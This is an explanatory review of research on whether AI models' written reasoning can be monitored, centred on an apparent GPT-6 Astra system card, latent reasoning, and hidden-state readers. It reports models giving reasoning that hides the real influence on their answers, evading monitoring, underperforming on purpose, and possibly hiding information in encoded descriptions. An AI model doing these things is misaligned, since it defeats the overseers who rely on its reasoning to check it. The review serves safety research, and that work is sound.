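OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on a leading model. In its tests, a second model read Astra's written reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. This worked less well than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less reasoning, or sometimes none, and the gap narrowed when its reasoning was longer.

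In one test, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the written reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. Information that reached the answer from the prompt without passing through the written reasoning would produce this pattern, although the test didn't trace such a route.

Astra can also do much more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem each model can solve in a single forward pass, expressed as the time a person would need. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes. Models with the same hidden depth can evidently differ greatly in capability, so depth figures can't replace tests like this one.

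OpenAI also tested whether models can follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the history question it had been asked. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. The text contained no recognisable reasoning, so Astra presumably worked out the answer in its hidden states.

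Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that it hid reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from depth, but the maths result suggests that the range of such tasks is growing quickly. In several tests, monitors that also had access to the model's actions caught more, though they were much less reliable at detecting deliberate underperformance.

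OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the company's ability to rely on written reasoning as "progressively diminishing". He gives several reasons:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

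### Turning hidden states into words

If the text reveals less of the reasoning, a monitor could try to read the hidden states directly. It could use the logit lens or a natural language autoencoder, in which a retrained copy of the model describes an internal vector in words. The copy is trained to write descriptions from which another network can reconstruct the vector.

The case for optimism rests on results like those from DiffusionGemma, where a simple lens recovered enough information to run the model without loss. Pachocki also expects combining written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals to be useful. In principle, such monitors could read the cached keys and values, and so cover routes that can't be monitored from the text alone.

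Sheffield and colleagues are more sceptical. They doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and expect them to work less well on larger models. They also point out that optimising a description for reconstruction may turn it into a code. If the description is long enough to allow near-perfect reconstruction, it can look like an ordinary explanation while its words mainly store information for the reconstruction. Rewording the description and checking whether the reconstruction still works would expose codes that depend on exact wording, but not codes that consistently give words a secret meaning, such as using "good" to mean "bad".

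Even an accurate description of a model's hidden states may concern information the model doesn't use. After a comparison with matched controls, Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent states are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Anyone using a monitor therefore needs evidence that changing what the monitor reads also changes the model's answer.

DiffusionGemma's vectors tend to resemble word embeddings because its designers built them from token probabilities. Engels and colleagues caution that a model without that constraint, or one trained with much more reinforcement learning, might be far harder to interpret.

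### Whether leading developers use latent reasoning

Google has released a model, DiffusionGemma, that passes hidden vectors between reasoning steps, though it isn't the company's flagship. The case of OpenAI's Astra is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that Astra loops through some of its layers several times before it produces a token, which The Information had reported first. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more details later. Raschka, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, treats the reports about the architecture as rumours and questions whether looping hides written reasoning.

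Pachocki also said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would rule out anything like a thousand latent steps. Sheffield and colleagues think that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have contributed to its lower monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but this leaves open the possibility that extra depth helps Astra solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

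Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets, since looping saves computing power and competitors may take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard with technical specifications. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report opaque depth. Developers could report it as a multiple of a public model's depth without disclosing their own model's architecture.
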